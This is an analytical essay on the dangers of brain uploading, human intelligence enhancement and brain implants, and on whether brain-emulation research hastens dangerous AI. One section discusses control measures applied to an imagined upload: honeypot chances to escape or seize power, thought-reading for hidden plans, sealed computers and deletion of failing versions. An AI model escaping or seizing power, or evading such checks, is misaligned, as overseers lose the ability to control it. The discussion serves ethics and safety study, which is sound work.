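Someone who steals a copy of a woman's uploaded mind gets a trained worker without paying for the training. The thief can question a thousand copies, each in a different way, and restart any that become suspicious. Before he negotiates with the real woman, he can rehearse on a copy until he finds an offer or threat that works. He could also edit a copy's loyalties and send it back in her place. If she guards a laboratory or commands troops, the theft endangers her whole country.

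Speed adds to an attacker's advantage. If security staff take ten minutes to answer an alarm, an intruder running at a thousand times human speed experiences almost a week in which to work. Uploads could defend computers just as quickly, but they would have to protect every machine and backup, and a single mistake could let a thief in. A country that expected to lose this contest would have a reason to steal first, or to attack before a rival could use what it had stolen. This is why Eckersley and Sandberg link the danger of uploading to the balance between attackers and defenders. Shulman's treaties also depend on this balance, because an inspector is worthless if an enemy can alter its program.

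Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative support for open software also assumes that computers can be secured. If they can be, openness would prevent a monopoly and let outsiders check the code for hidden commands. Otherwise, it would help thieves run the minds they steal. A project could publish the program that runs uploads and keep the scans private. That would preserve most of the benefit of openness, though it would not protect anyone whose scan had already leaked.

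### Harm to the uploads

The first human uploads will probably be faulty, and a faulty mind may suffer without being able to say so. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) starts with emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain, and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with living animals. According to Gizmodo, he thinks it may be best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental processes as its original. Researchers should therefore give virtual painkillers to a virtual mouse. By the same rule, they should treat a confused human upload as a patient rather than a faulty program.

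Deletion is harder to judge. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that death usually combines several harms. It may involve suffering, and it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. An upload who restarts from yesterday's backup loses only a day, which he calls a partial death. But if a copy has lived apart from the others for ten years, deleting it destroys ten years of memories and friendships that exist nowhere else. The 24 copies that Shulman's employer deletes each day are much closer to the upload who loses a day, though a copy might still become frightened in its last few minutes.

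Forced labour would be easy to impose, because an upload can't leave a computer that belongs to someone else. The computer's owner can stop the upload, slow it down or make it repeat the same day. The philosopher Chomanski treats this vulnerability as a central ethical problem of emulation and looks to institutional design for remedies. Hanson's contracts would help a little, since a copy would remember agreeing to its terms. But the person who signed may have expected to be the copy with a long and pleasant life, and a copy that wakes up with an hour to live can't renegotiate.

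The law has not settled how to treat uploaded minds and their copies. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release on Sandberg's paper, raises the question of the legal status of several copies running at once. A court might have to decide which copy owned the original's house and was still married to her husband, or whether all the copies belonged to the company that had made the scan. ORF (2026), a comment from an Indian think tank, notes that the rights now proposed for brain data, such as a right to psychological continuity, mainly protect individuals. If the right to psychological continuity applied to uploads, it might forbid the daily resets that keep Shulman's copies loyal.

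### When safety measures wrong the upload

Bradley and Saad use Emma, an imaginary upload made in 2080, to illustrate the conflict between safety and good treatment. A company builds her from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. She spends several million subjective years in confusion before her thoughts resemble a dream or a psychosis, and about another million before they make sense. The company then tests and corrects her for ten million more subjective years, which takes just under two calendar years. Copies of her undergo another ten billion subjective years of tests before the company sells her to the public, with special editions for armies and dictatorships.

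Each step has a safety purpose, but most would be serious wrongs if someone did them to a human being.

| Safety measure | Purpose | If done to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Giving her false chances to escape or seize power | To see what she does when she believes nobody can stop her | Deception |
| Reading her thoughts | To find hidden plans | Surveillance |
| Changing goals that conflict with the company's | To make her safe | Brainwashing |
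| Keeping her on a sealed computer | To prevent escape | Imprisonment of an innocent person |
| Limiting her abilities | To keep her controllable | Stunting |
| Deleting versions that fail | To remove dangerous ones | Killing |

Bradley and Saad add four more wrongs: creating her for such a purpose, making her suffer, exploiting her labour, and denying her any say in the laws that govern her. They argue that a developer would have to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, and any others that people have failed to imagine. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, or that a typical upload would endure all these wrongs.

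The developer of a language model can reply that probably nobody is being deceived or imprisoned. That reply is much weaker for an upload, which reproduces the structure that makes people conscious, if anything physical does. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, argues that if two beings deserve different treatment, there must be some relevant difference between them. Being made of silicon is not obviously a relevant difference. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put less than a 1 per cent chance on Emma's interests mattering as much as a human's. Even at 1 per cent, the ten billion years of tests carry the same expected weight as 100 million years of human life.

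The company might answer that Emma's life is good overall, but helping a colleague get a pay rise does not make it acceptable to punch her, and a later copy's happiness does not compensate an earlier copy that was deleted. The company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, they will create the race they fear. Making Emma want the treatment would not justify it either, because the company would have to mistreat her to produce that wish.

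Uploading a single volunteer partly avoids this last problem, because she can consent before the scan. Her upload would also start with coherent thoughts and familiar values, so it would need far less correction than Emma. However, medical research lets volunteers withdraw at any time, and an upload can't withdraw from a test that works only if she doesn't know about it. The daily resets and secret trials that would keep uploads safe are therefore still hard to justify, even in the most favourable case.

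Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest a moratorium on more advanced systems. If that is unrealistic, they suggest legal protection and a tax that rises with both the signs of moral status and the severity of the treatment. There may be time to write such laws, because respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, thought uploads would probably arrive only in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all. It is also easier to consider uploads' interests impartially while nobody earns a living from them.

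Governments could not simply extend human rights to every copy. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that present norms will not always suit minds so different from ours. If every copy could vote, for example, an upload in a town of 10,000 voters could win an election by making 10,001 copies of herself the night before. Giving each family of copies one vote would prevent this, but a copy who had lived apart for fifty years would then have no vote of her own. A limit on copying would be fairer to her, but to enforce it, a government would have to know what was running on every computer large enough to hold a mind.

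## The dangers of making people more intelligent

Making people more intelligent through genes, drugs or implants avoids most of the dangers of uploading, because nobody can copy a biological person overnight, run her at a thousand times normal speed or restore her from a backup. But enhanced people could still do more good and more harm than others, in a world that is also building advanced AI. Their effect would depend largely on what they chose to work on.

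### The case that enhancement lowers the risk from AI

Benson-Tilsen made the case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), then collected every objection he could think of in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He is discussing gains of 30 to 50 IQ points and assumes that everyone would have access to them. He also assumes that AI of roughly human level will kill everyone unless somebody first solves the alignment problem, which he considers extremely hard.

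One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments is the reversal test, which he takes from Bostrom. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. If they are right, either more intelligence would lower it or the present level happens to be the one that minimizes it, which would be a strange coincidence. Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not a proof, and his sequel gives a counterargument. Laws, schools and regulators have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change in either direction might disrupt them. The present level of intelligence could therefore be the best one for present institutions without any coincidence.

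He also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to treat the patient afterwards. Likewise, an AI that causes destruction is much easier to build than one that reliably helps people. Researchers who only want a powerful AI can learn from each failure, while those who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt and have to rely on theory. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than destruction, at least if enough of it goes into safety.

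More intelligent people might also see the danger sooner. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood will be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, when most people still see a small number. Benson-Tilsen thinks that the leaders of AI companies, who don't want to die either, would be more cautious if the risk felt equally concrete to them. They can tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if it were called lethal by thousands of people plainly more able and better informed than themselves. He grants that very intelligent people can still deceive themselves, especially when money is involved.

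Finally, enhanced scientists might cure diseases and create enough wealth to weaken the case for taking risks with AI. A commenter on *New cause area*, a forum debate that Benson-Tilsen opened in March 2026, doubts this. The commenter argues that companies are building AI because they expect it to arrive sooner than enhanced people, cost less and need no sleep, rather than because they fear a shortage of geniuses.

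### Faster AI research

Many enhanced people might build AI themselves. Benson-Tilsen divides AI research into "Red" work, which applies far more computing power and money to methods that already succeed, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would speed up Blue research the most, because it lacks difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since a few people can do it on ordinary computers, without a large data centre that inspectors could find. Red research would benefit too, because it has the money and prestige to recruit able young people, as it does today despite years of public warnings.

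Enhancement would speed up regulation much less than AI research. Campaigners already know how to explain the dangers of AI, but they have to persuade many people one at a time. Politicians need time to absorb the message and negotiate with one another, and nearly all of them will have been born before enhancement. Suppose it would take 20 years to develop dangerous AI and 15 years to agree on a treaty against it. If enhancement halves the research time but takes only one year off the diplomacy, the treaty will come four years after dangerous AI instead of five years before it.

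Even an equal speed-up for alignment and for AI development would not change which finishes first. If alignment needs 40 years and dangerous AI needs 30, doubling the pace of both gives 20 and 15, and alignment still loses. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect that alignment would in fact gain less:

- AI developers can try many ideas and quickly see which ones work. The worst alignment problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet, so experiments reveal less about them.
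- A new training method can combine with dozens of existing designs. Progress in alignment often consists of learning that a whole class of solutions will fail, which is useful but produces fewer new ideas.
- A thousand developers can work on a thousand projects at once. Alignment researchers first have to understand the known constraints, or they waste years on an approach that somebody has already ruled out. He compares this with a famous open problem in computer science, where mathematicians have proved that certain strategies can never work.
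- Alignment depends more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, and a higher IQ brings only some of these.

Many fairly intelligent people would thus help AI development a great deal, whereas alignment may need a few extraordinary ones. The claim about alignment fits theoretical work on superintelligence better than the rest of the field. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on existing models, such as finding and changing the internal pattern for flattery, and that work can be divided among many people about as easily as AI development can. How much alignment would gain from many fairly intelligent people therefore depends on whether the results of such experiments will hold for far more capable systems.

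Benson-Tilsen's general answer to objections of this kind is that if society sends its most able people into dangerous research, that is itself a hard problem, and solving it will also take intelligence. This answer is sound if there is time. But an enhanced generation would have to reform society's incentives before they drew many of its own members into dangerous research, and the companies would start recruiting as soon as the first of them left school.

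### Intelligence without wisdom

One worry about enhancement is that it would raise the abilities that IQ tests measure without improving judgement. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who wakes up with the strength of an adult. The child would be fairly safe to be around if it also had an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be a disaster. Developers would probably aim for IQ because it is easy to measure, and there is no comparable test for wisdom.

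Other people might also find it hard to guide someone much more intelligent than themselves. Parents, teachers and courts rely on telling when a person is lying or mistaken, and on arguments that have worked on others. Both may fail with a child who finds the flaws in every argument by the age of ten. The families who use the technology first may be unusually willing to break norms, and may pass this trait on to their children. If enhanced people face hostility, some will feel that they owe society nothing. If they are admired instead, they may become overconfident, and a close-knit first generation could all make the same mistake about AI.

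All of this is speculation about people who don't exist, but we can look at what very intelligent people do today, and Wei Dai finds their record discouraging. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he supposes that his own IQ is 145, which would leave about 11 million people with a higher one. Almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might not have heard of it, but that no longer explains their inaction. He concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would barely help with humanity's main weakness and could create new problems faster than people dealt with the old ones.

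Another commenter pointed out that the figure of 11 million is based on a mistaken world average of 100, and Dai's revised estimates come to about six or seven million. The lower number doesn't weaken the argument. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking the question through, but expected to conclude that enhancement is valuable and that it is also important to improve other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to give enhanced children a healthy intellectual culture.

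Dai's observation shows that few highly intelligent people work on AI risk. They may still be more likely to do so than everyone else, in which case having more of them would mean more people working on it. The ratio of people who go into AI safety to people who go into AI development matters more. If that ratio is bad today and enhancement leaves it unchanged, both groups would grow, and we couldn't tell from that alone whether enhancement reduces the risk.

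niplav raises the same difficulty about implants. AI developers are already very intelligent, so if their work endangers everyone, they must lack something else, which might be called wisdom. But niplav also considers the possibility that no such separate trait exists, and that people come to worry about AI mostly because they happened to meet the right arguments. Greater intelligence would then help, since people could take in more arguments and judge them faster.

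Despite his objection, Dai thinks the best bet is to pause AI and improve human intelligence genetically, then let the enhanced people work out AI safety and the underlying philosophy. The pause is important because it would stop those people from speeding up AI development in the meantime.

### A few people who want to do harm

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that enhancing intelligence is dangerous even if nearly everyone uses it well. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument as five claims:

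1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed it up.
3. In a population as large as ours, a few people will want to do so.
4. Moral enhancement strong enough to prevent this is not possible now, or likely to be soon.
5. Until it is, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

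They use "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, by genetic or other biological means as well as education. They think moral enhancement should be compulsory if a safe and effective method is ever found.

A modest rise in average intelligence can multiply the number of people with extremely high intelligence. Suppose that designing a deadly virus takes an IQ of at least 145, and that one in a million of the people who could do it would want to. With eight billion people and an average IQ of 100, there would be about 11 potential attackers. If enhancement raised everyone's IQ by 15 points, the number of people above 145 would grow 17-fold, and there would be about 180 potential attackers. This calculation is crude, and a real attacker would also need training and equipment.

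Harris denies that it is easier to do harm than good. In 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit stopped a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved the 290 people on board within moments. Vaccines have saved more people than most weapons have killed. Persson and Savulescu (2011) make the stronger argument on this point in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. They reply that chances to save many people are rare. Almost anyone who drives could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never be able to save as many. A life also depends on countless conditions. Removing any one of them is enough to end it, but someone who saves a life secures only one, and the others must still hold.

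Harris is more persuasive about the harm of waiting. If governments held back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, people would go on dying of diseases that faster science might have cured. Better thinking, unlike better motives, might also prevent catastrophes caused by carelessness or incompetence. He adds that much immorality rests on false beliefs, such as those racists usually hold about the people they hate, so education and clearer thinking are themselves forms of moral enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* likewise doubts that the two kinds of enhancement are separate enough for anyone to pursue one without the other. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, point out that slower cognitive progress would also delay the discovery of moral enhancement.

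Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed such a delay. They said faster science was worse in one respect, not worse overall, and they want researchers to pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. This removes much of the disagreement, but their remedy still has a serious weakness. If a handful of people can destroy everything, moral enhancement has to reach almost everyone, and a programme that worked on 99.9 per cent of humanity would miss eight million people. The programme would also require a government able to alter its citizens' motives, and a bad government might define goodness as obedience. Controls on dangerous materials and laboratories look more promising because they don't depend on reforming anyone's character.

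Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harming people is easier than helping them, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Who is right depends on what malicious people can already do. If they can already cause a catastrophe, more intelligence adds little to the danger and helps defenders a lot. But if they are just short of being able to, enhancement could give them the ability, and defenders might need years to catch up. The answer may differ from one weapon to another.

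### Unequal access and pressure to enhance

Enhancement will probably be expensive at first. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns that changing the genes of future children could bring new forms of inequality, discrimination and conflict, and a new era of eugenics. It says more than 40 countries formally prohibit such changes. A critic in *New cause area* suggests, based on history, that if Bulgarians improved their children's genes and Romanians banned the practice, Bulgarians would come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly.

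Benson-Tilsen answers that enhanced children would vary so much in ability and background that no clear line would separate them from others. This is convincing for small gains. If selection adds 5 IQ points and the spread stays the same, an unenhanced person would still score higher than an enhanced one in about 41 per cent of random pairings. If it adds 30 points, the figure drops to about 8 per cent, and the difference would be hard to miss in any classroom or job interview. The strong enhancement he hopes will help with AI is therefore the most likely to divide people into visible groups.

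He wants the technology to be cheap and widely available partly for this reason. But he thinks a ban would usually be a greater wrong than unequal use. According to *The principle of genomic liberty*, most uses are not so abhorrent that a state should prevent them by force. He admits he has thought mainly about inequality within one country and is unsure how to approach inequality between countries.

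The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely judges any enhancement by its safety, its fairness and the absence of coercion, according to Stanford Magazine's *Danger Ahead*. Coercion can come from social pressure as well as from the police. Once half the children in a school have been enhanced, parents who would rather not alter their own child's genes may feel they have to. Their child might later resent either choice. Enhancing consenting adults would avoid part of this problem, but the genetic methods with the largest expected effects work only before birth.

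A dictatorship might order its citizens to have enhanced children, and select for obedience as well as intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replies that dictators could already force couples to use IVF and test their embryos, and as far as he knows they don't, perhaps because controlling reproduction takes violence on a huge scale. He accepts that dictators would be more tempted as the methods improved. He would oppose any research on genetic scores for obedience, and he hopes a liberal democracy will develop the technology first and set an example.

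Rivalry between states could undo these hopes. If one country began a large programme, others might feel obliged to follow, and to enhance even citizens who didn't want it. An essay published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, says it is alarmist to talk of the United States falling behind in gene editing, and suggests that the real motives for such talk are scientific prestige and a lucrative market. Several of the supposed competitors, including Canada, Germany and France, have banned the use of edited embryos in pregnancy.

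A race in genetics would be slow, because the first enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up. But Benson-Tilsen notes that a government afraid of being overtaken by another country's enhanced generation might push harder for advanced AI in the meantime, and that AI companies might hurry for the same reason. Announcing an enhancement programme could therefore raise the risk from AI long before any enhanced person was old enough to reduce it.

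### Implants that others can attack, read or control

Brain implants would give AI developers the same benefits as everyone else, so niplav expects widespread devices that raise only intelligence to be neutral for AI safety on balance. Implants might also let other people gain access to the user's brain, a danger that genetic enhancement and drugs do not create.

In a study of brain-computer interfaces and long-term dictatorship, Rafferty (2021) says an attacker could steal passwords or blackmail material through a device that reads the brain. If the device also stimulates the brain, the attacker could cause pain, move a limb or change a mood. Other medical implants have had security flaws. In 2017, American regulators approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings. The regulators knew of no patient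 harmed by such an attack. Attacks that steal thoughts or steer decisions remain hypothetical, partly because few people have brain implants and those implants do little.

The loss of mental privacy has gone further in the laboratory. Rafferty cites experiments in which devices distinguished positive from negative emotions, translated brain activity into speech, and detected that people recognised something they could not consciously remember having seen. Police could use recognition signals to test whether a prisoner knew a dissident's face. Companies would have commercial reasons to store the recordings, and governments could then demand them. However, a sign of recognition doesn't reveal what the prisoner thinks of the dissident. Recent speech implants work with cooperative patients who spend time training the system. Nobody has shown that a device can reliably read an unwilling person's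 political opinions, so Rafferty's prediction that implants would detect dissent "without fail" is conjecture.

His main concern is a device that can write to the brain as well as read from it. Dictatorships fall when citizens rebel, soldiers refuse orders or members of the ruling circle turn on the leader. If a state could detect disloyal thoughts and punish them with pain, or make loyalty pleasant and anger impossible, these things might never happen. Nuclear weapons would deter foreign invaders. Democracies would still sometimes collapse into dictatorships, but no dictatorship would ever end, so eventually every country would be one.

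A simple model shows how much depends on whether dictatorships can ever end. Suppose that each free country has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year, and each dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of becoming free. In the long run, two-thirds of countries are free. If a dictatorship's chance of becoming free falls to 0.1 per cent, only one-sixth are. If it falls to zero, half of the countries that started free have become dictatorships after about 140 years, nine-tenths after about 460, and eventually all of them. Implants could therefore do enormous damage even if they sometimes failed, but the outcome would be permanent only if they never did.

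Perfect control through implants seems unlikely. People have to design and install the implants and run the system. *The Borg are coming*, a short online comment, points out that these people decide what a device reads and writes. An official who could adjust everyone's loyalty could redirect it to himself. The ruler could also die without an agreed successor. According to Rafferty, an electromagnetic pulse could disable every implant in an area, and foreign hackers might switch the devices off, although a state that expected such attacks would prepare for them.

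There is little evidence that brain stimulation could control a person's loyalties. Doctors routinely use it to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers have known since the 1960s that it can set off or suppress emotions. But making a patient feel calm for an hour is much easier than making him love a particular government for decades, and no experiment has come close to that. *The Borg are coming* describes a scenario in which dictators wire prisoners into a network as unwilling parts of a state AI. This would make sense only if brains could do something that computers could not do more cheaply, and there is little sign of that.

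Implanting a whole population would also take a long time. If a country of 50 million people had 1,000 surgical teams and each operated on ten people a day, the programme would last almost 14 years, giving people plenty of time to resist. But a ruler might not need to implant everyone. The same teams could implant 500,000 soldiers, police and officials in 50 days, and those are the people whose refusal to obey has brought down governments in the past. This smaller programme is more worrying because the ruler could begin it before most citizens had reason to fear for themselves.

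Rafferty considers banning non-medical implants, limiting data collection and encouraging devices that sit outside the skull and only read brain activity. He is not confident in any of these measures, because governments often suspend protections in a crisis and consumer devices are easy for other countries to buy and copy. He thinks action would be easier now than later, when more countries might depend on such control. For now, surgery is the strongest barrier, and a company that replaced it with something painless would weaken that barrier for everybody.

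### One enhanced person and one autonomous AI

A single enhanced person could in principle cause as much harm as a single AI. Someone just intelligent enough to engineer a deadly virus might kill millions by releasing it. But she would probably need a laboratory, materials and some years of preparation, and the police could arrest her at any point. To gain lasting power over a country, she would also need the help of many other people, who might refuse.

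Enhanced humans and AIs differ far more in speed. If an enhanced scientist did ten times as much work as an ordinary expert, she would do 400 years of expert work in a forty-year career, after about twenty years of growing up. An AI that only matched the ordinary expert but ran as 10,000 copies would do the same amount in about two weeks. The AI could also continue on other computers if someone shut one down, whereas the scientist has one body, has to sleep and will eventually die.

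She would also start with human feelings and a human upbringing. niplav therefore considers extremely intelligent people less dangerous than AI, but warns that they might become drunk with power, or disoriented on discovering that the world was not as they had believed. A commenter on *New cause area* thinks people may be even more dangerous than AI, because tribal loyalties and strong emotions drive them. Most highly intelligent people so far have done no unusual harm, which is evidence against this view. But that evidence covers only the present human range, and enhancement might go well beyond it.

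Enhanced people are harder to control than software in one way, because they have legal rights. A government can legally inspect, restrict or delete an AI, but an enhanced citizen has a right to privacy and a fair trial, and nobody may lock her up for what she might do. For most purposes, the slow arrival of such people makes up for this, because each generation can learn from the one before it and change the rules. Their slow arrival would not help if one of them built a superintelligent AI before anyone could make it safe, which would turn a slow and limited danger into a fast one.

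## Whether brain-emulation research brings dangerous AI sooner

Research on uploading may also speed up AI. Scientists who try to copy a brain have to find out how its parts work, and AI developers could use their findings long before the first upload exists. If most attempts stop halfway, they could increase the danger by helping AI developers without producing an upload. Someone might therefore oppose these attempts even if they think a world with uploads would be safer.

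### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain it copies. A simulation only has to produce similar behaviour. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

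Emulating a brain requires a map of its connections, called a connectome, recordings of its neurons at work, and a model that fits both. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in the first complete connectome, published in 1986 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording is further behind. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings cover about half of the roundworm's neurons and 1 per cent of a mouse's.

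The entries for fish, mice and humans below describe the position in late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | What models reproduce | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in about ten animals | Zigzag movement towards a chemical | More than half of the neurons, learning, many chemical signals |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Holding the eyes steady, swimming along with moving surroundings | Most circuits, and much of the detail of the cells |
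| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Feeding, grooming, detecting movement | Learning, hormones, states such as hunger |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring | Nearly all of the real wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | No particular behaviour, since the largest runs only test the computers | Nearly all of the real wiring |

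A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had the roundworm's diagram for forty years and still have no faithful emulation. Up to half of the connections can differ from one worm to another, and the neurons also exchange chemical signals that the diagram does not show. More recordings of neural activity would help, but perhaps only slowly. One group used data from 284 worms to predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead, and would need data from about 8,400 worms to predict 180 steps ahead.

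Models of the fruit fly have come further. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built one from the connectome of an adult brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when they pass a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, which scales the strength of every connection, until activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. When they compared the model with experiments on real flies, 91 per cent of its 164 predictions were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests mainly concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. The model's neurons also do not fire until something stimulates them, and the model does not learn.

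In March 2026, the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon uses only a few. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into steps. What the virtual fly sees has little effect on its behaviour.

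According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulated worm brain to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk too. The fact that Eon's fly can walk is therefore weak evidence that its brain model is accurate. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly is not a full copy.

Two larger maps of the fly followed. In June, *Nature* published one of the whole nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map challenges the idea of central control, which suggests that a model of the brain alone leaves out part of what directs the body. According to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly in September, with more than 166,000 neurons and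 about 125 million connections. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. One gave a simulated fly playing *Doom* a simple form of learning by stimulating two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The fly that seems to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, for example, makes little use of what it sees and fails on songs other than the one its programmer trained it on.

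Larger brains will take much longer. Maximilian Schons, one of the survey's co-authors, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that this would take up to 17 years and several billion dollars. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s at the earliest and a human one by the late 2040s, but thinks the human one could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

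Even those emulations might be unable to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues' web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, does not include learning in its minimum requirements for a brain emulation. Yet learning is probably the ability AI developers would most like to copy.

### Why partial emulations could help AI developers first

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that a true upload could be a great help against dangerous AI, but objects to the research that would lead to one. An upload needs accurate wiring, accurate models of many kinds of neuron, the chemical signals between cells, and the slow changes that let people learn. Some of these are much harder to study than others, so scientists may understand several of them years before the rest, and could build partial emulations in the meantime. Even a very accurate long-term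 model of a single neuron would count, because a partial emulation doesn't have to talk or think.

AI developers could use such pieces without waiting for the rest. Suppose neuroscientists discover how the cortex learns from so few examples, but not what makes people care about one another. An AI company could put the learning rule into its next model straight away, but an uploading project would have to keep working, because an emulated person without that concern would be unsafe to run. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect brain data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

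A project might try to keep its findings secret until it had a complete upload, but according to the essay, this is unlikely to work. The research would take many years and many specialists, some of whom would leave for other jobs. Rivals would also learn what to try just from hearing that a method had succeeded.

The project could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, but a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which AI developers could then enlarge and train. Leaving out the brain's learning rules would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of reach, but the upload would resemble the person for only perhaps a minute. The author thinks this upload would be about as useful as a present-day language model. One commenter is more hopeful and suggests arranging many short-lived copies so that each does a small part of a longer task.

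The essay estimates that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems in brain emulation would be bad, while solving practically all of them would be very good. Suppose a project has twenty problems to solve. After solving one, it has little that anyone can use. After twelve, AI companies can use the learning rules it has found, but it still has no upload. After nineteen, it may have a powerful mind that is not quite a person, and it must solve the last problem to get a person it can trust.

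The shape of this curve is a guess. The new fly map supports the claim that outsiders quickly find their own uses for brain data, but none of those uses produced a better AI. The author admits that neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have managed to emulate. If that is right, we cannot judge from the past how much the next discoveries would help.

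### The case for mapping brains anyway

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that a project aimed at complete uploads would probably do harm. But he has argued since 2023 that mapping the brain's connections could make AI safer, and he defends this view in the debate under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm, which could be dangerous if AI developers had it. Our innate drives come from elsewhere, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which contain a few thousand groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. If developers knew how the brain produces compassion, they might be able to give an AI something similar.

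A connectome would reveal little new about learning. It is a snapshot, so it may show what an animal has learned but not how, and thousands of studies have already examined the cortex. It could reveal much more about drives. Biologists describe only about ten of the specialised groups of neurons behind them each year, and describing 3,000 at that pace would take 300 years. A connectome wouldn't explain what each group does, but it could show which ones to study first.

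Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the pieces of cortex mapped so far don't include the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. AI developers rely on people's ratings of a model's answers, which shape its behaviour but may leave its internal drives unclear.

The essay argues that a published map would still make partial emulations easier to build. It also questions the bargain, because AI safety researchers have often accepted a little AI progress in return for alignment research, with bad results. Byrnes answers that this is a reason to examine each proposal strictly, not to reject them all. The disagreement is also about priorities. Almost all research into how the brain learns looks harmful to someone who mainly wants to delay AI, while someone who mainly wants to solve alignment may accept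 a small risk for a useful result. Byrnes's approach has the advantage of judging each project by what it would reveal. For example, researchers could avoid much of the danger by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first and leaving the cortex for later.

The essay acknowledges that mapping may be an exception. It also describes a case in which AI developers have already discovered the brain's main algorithms but have not yet built a dangerous AI with them, so an uploading project would reveal little new. The research could also be worthwhile if uploads that can't learn were easy to make and useful, or if partial emulations were harder to exploit than the author believes. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* adds that the neuroscience might improve safety long before uploads exist, for instance through better brain-computer interfaces.

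Others think AI is advancing too fast for brain research to make much difference. One commenter on the essay says that AI companies already improve their models without help from brain research, and that superintelligence will arrive anyway unless governments ban AI research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

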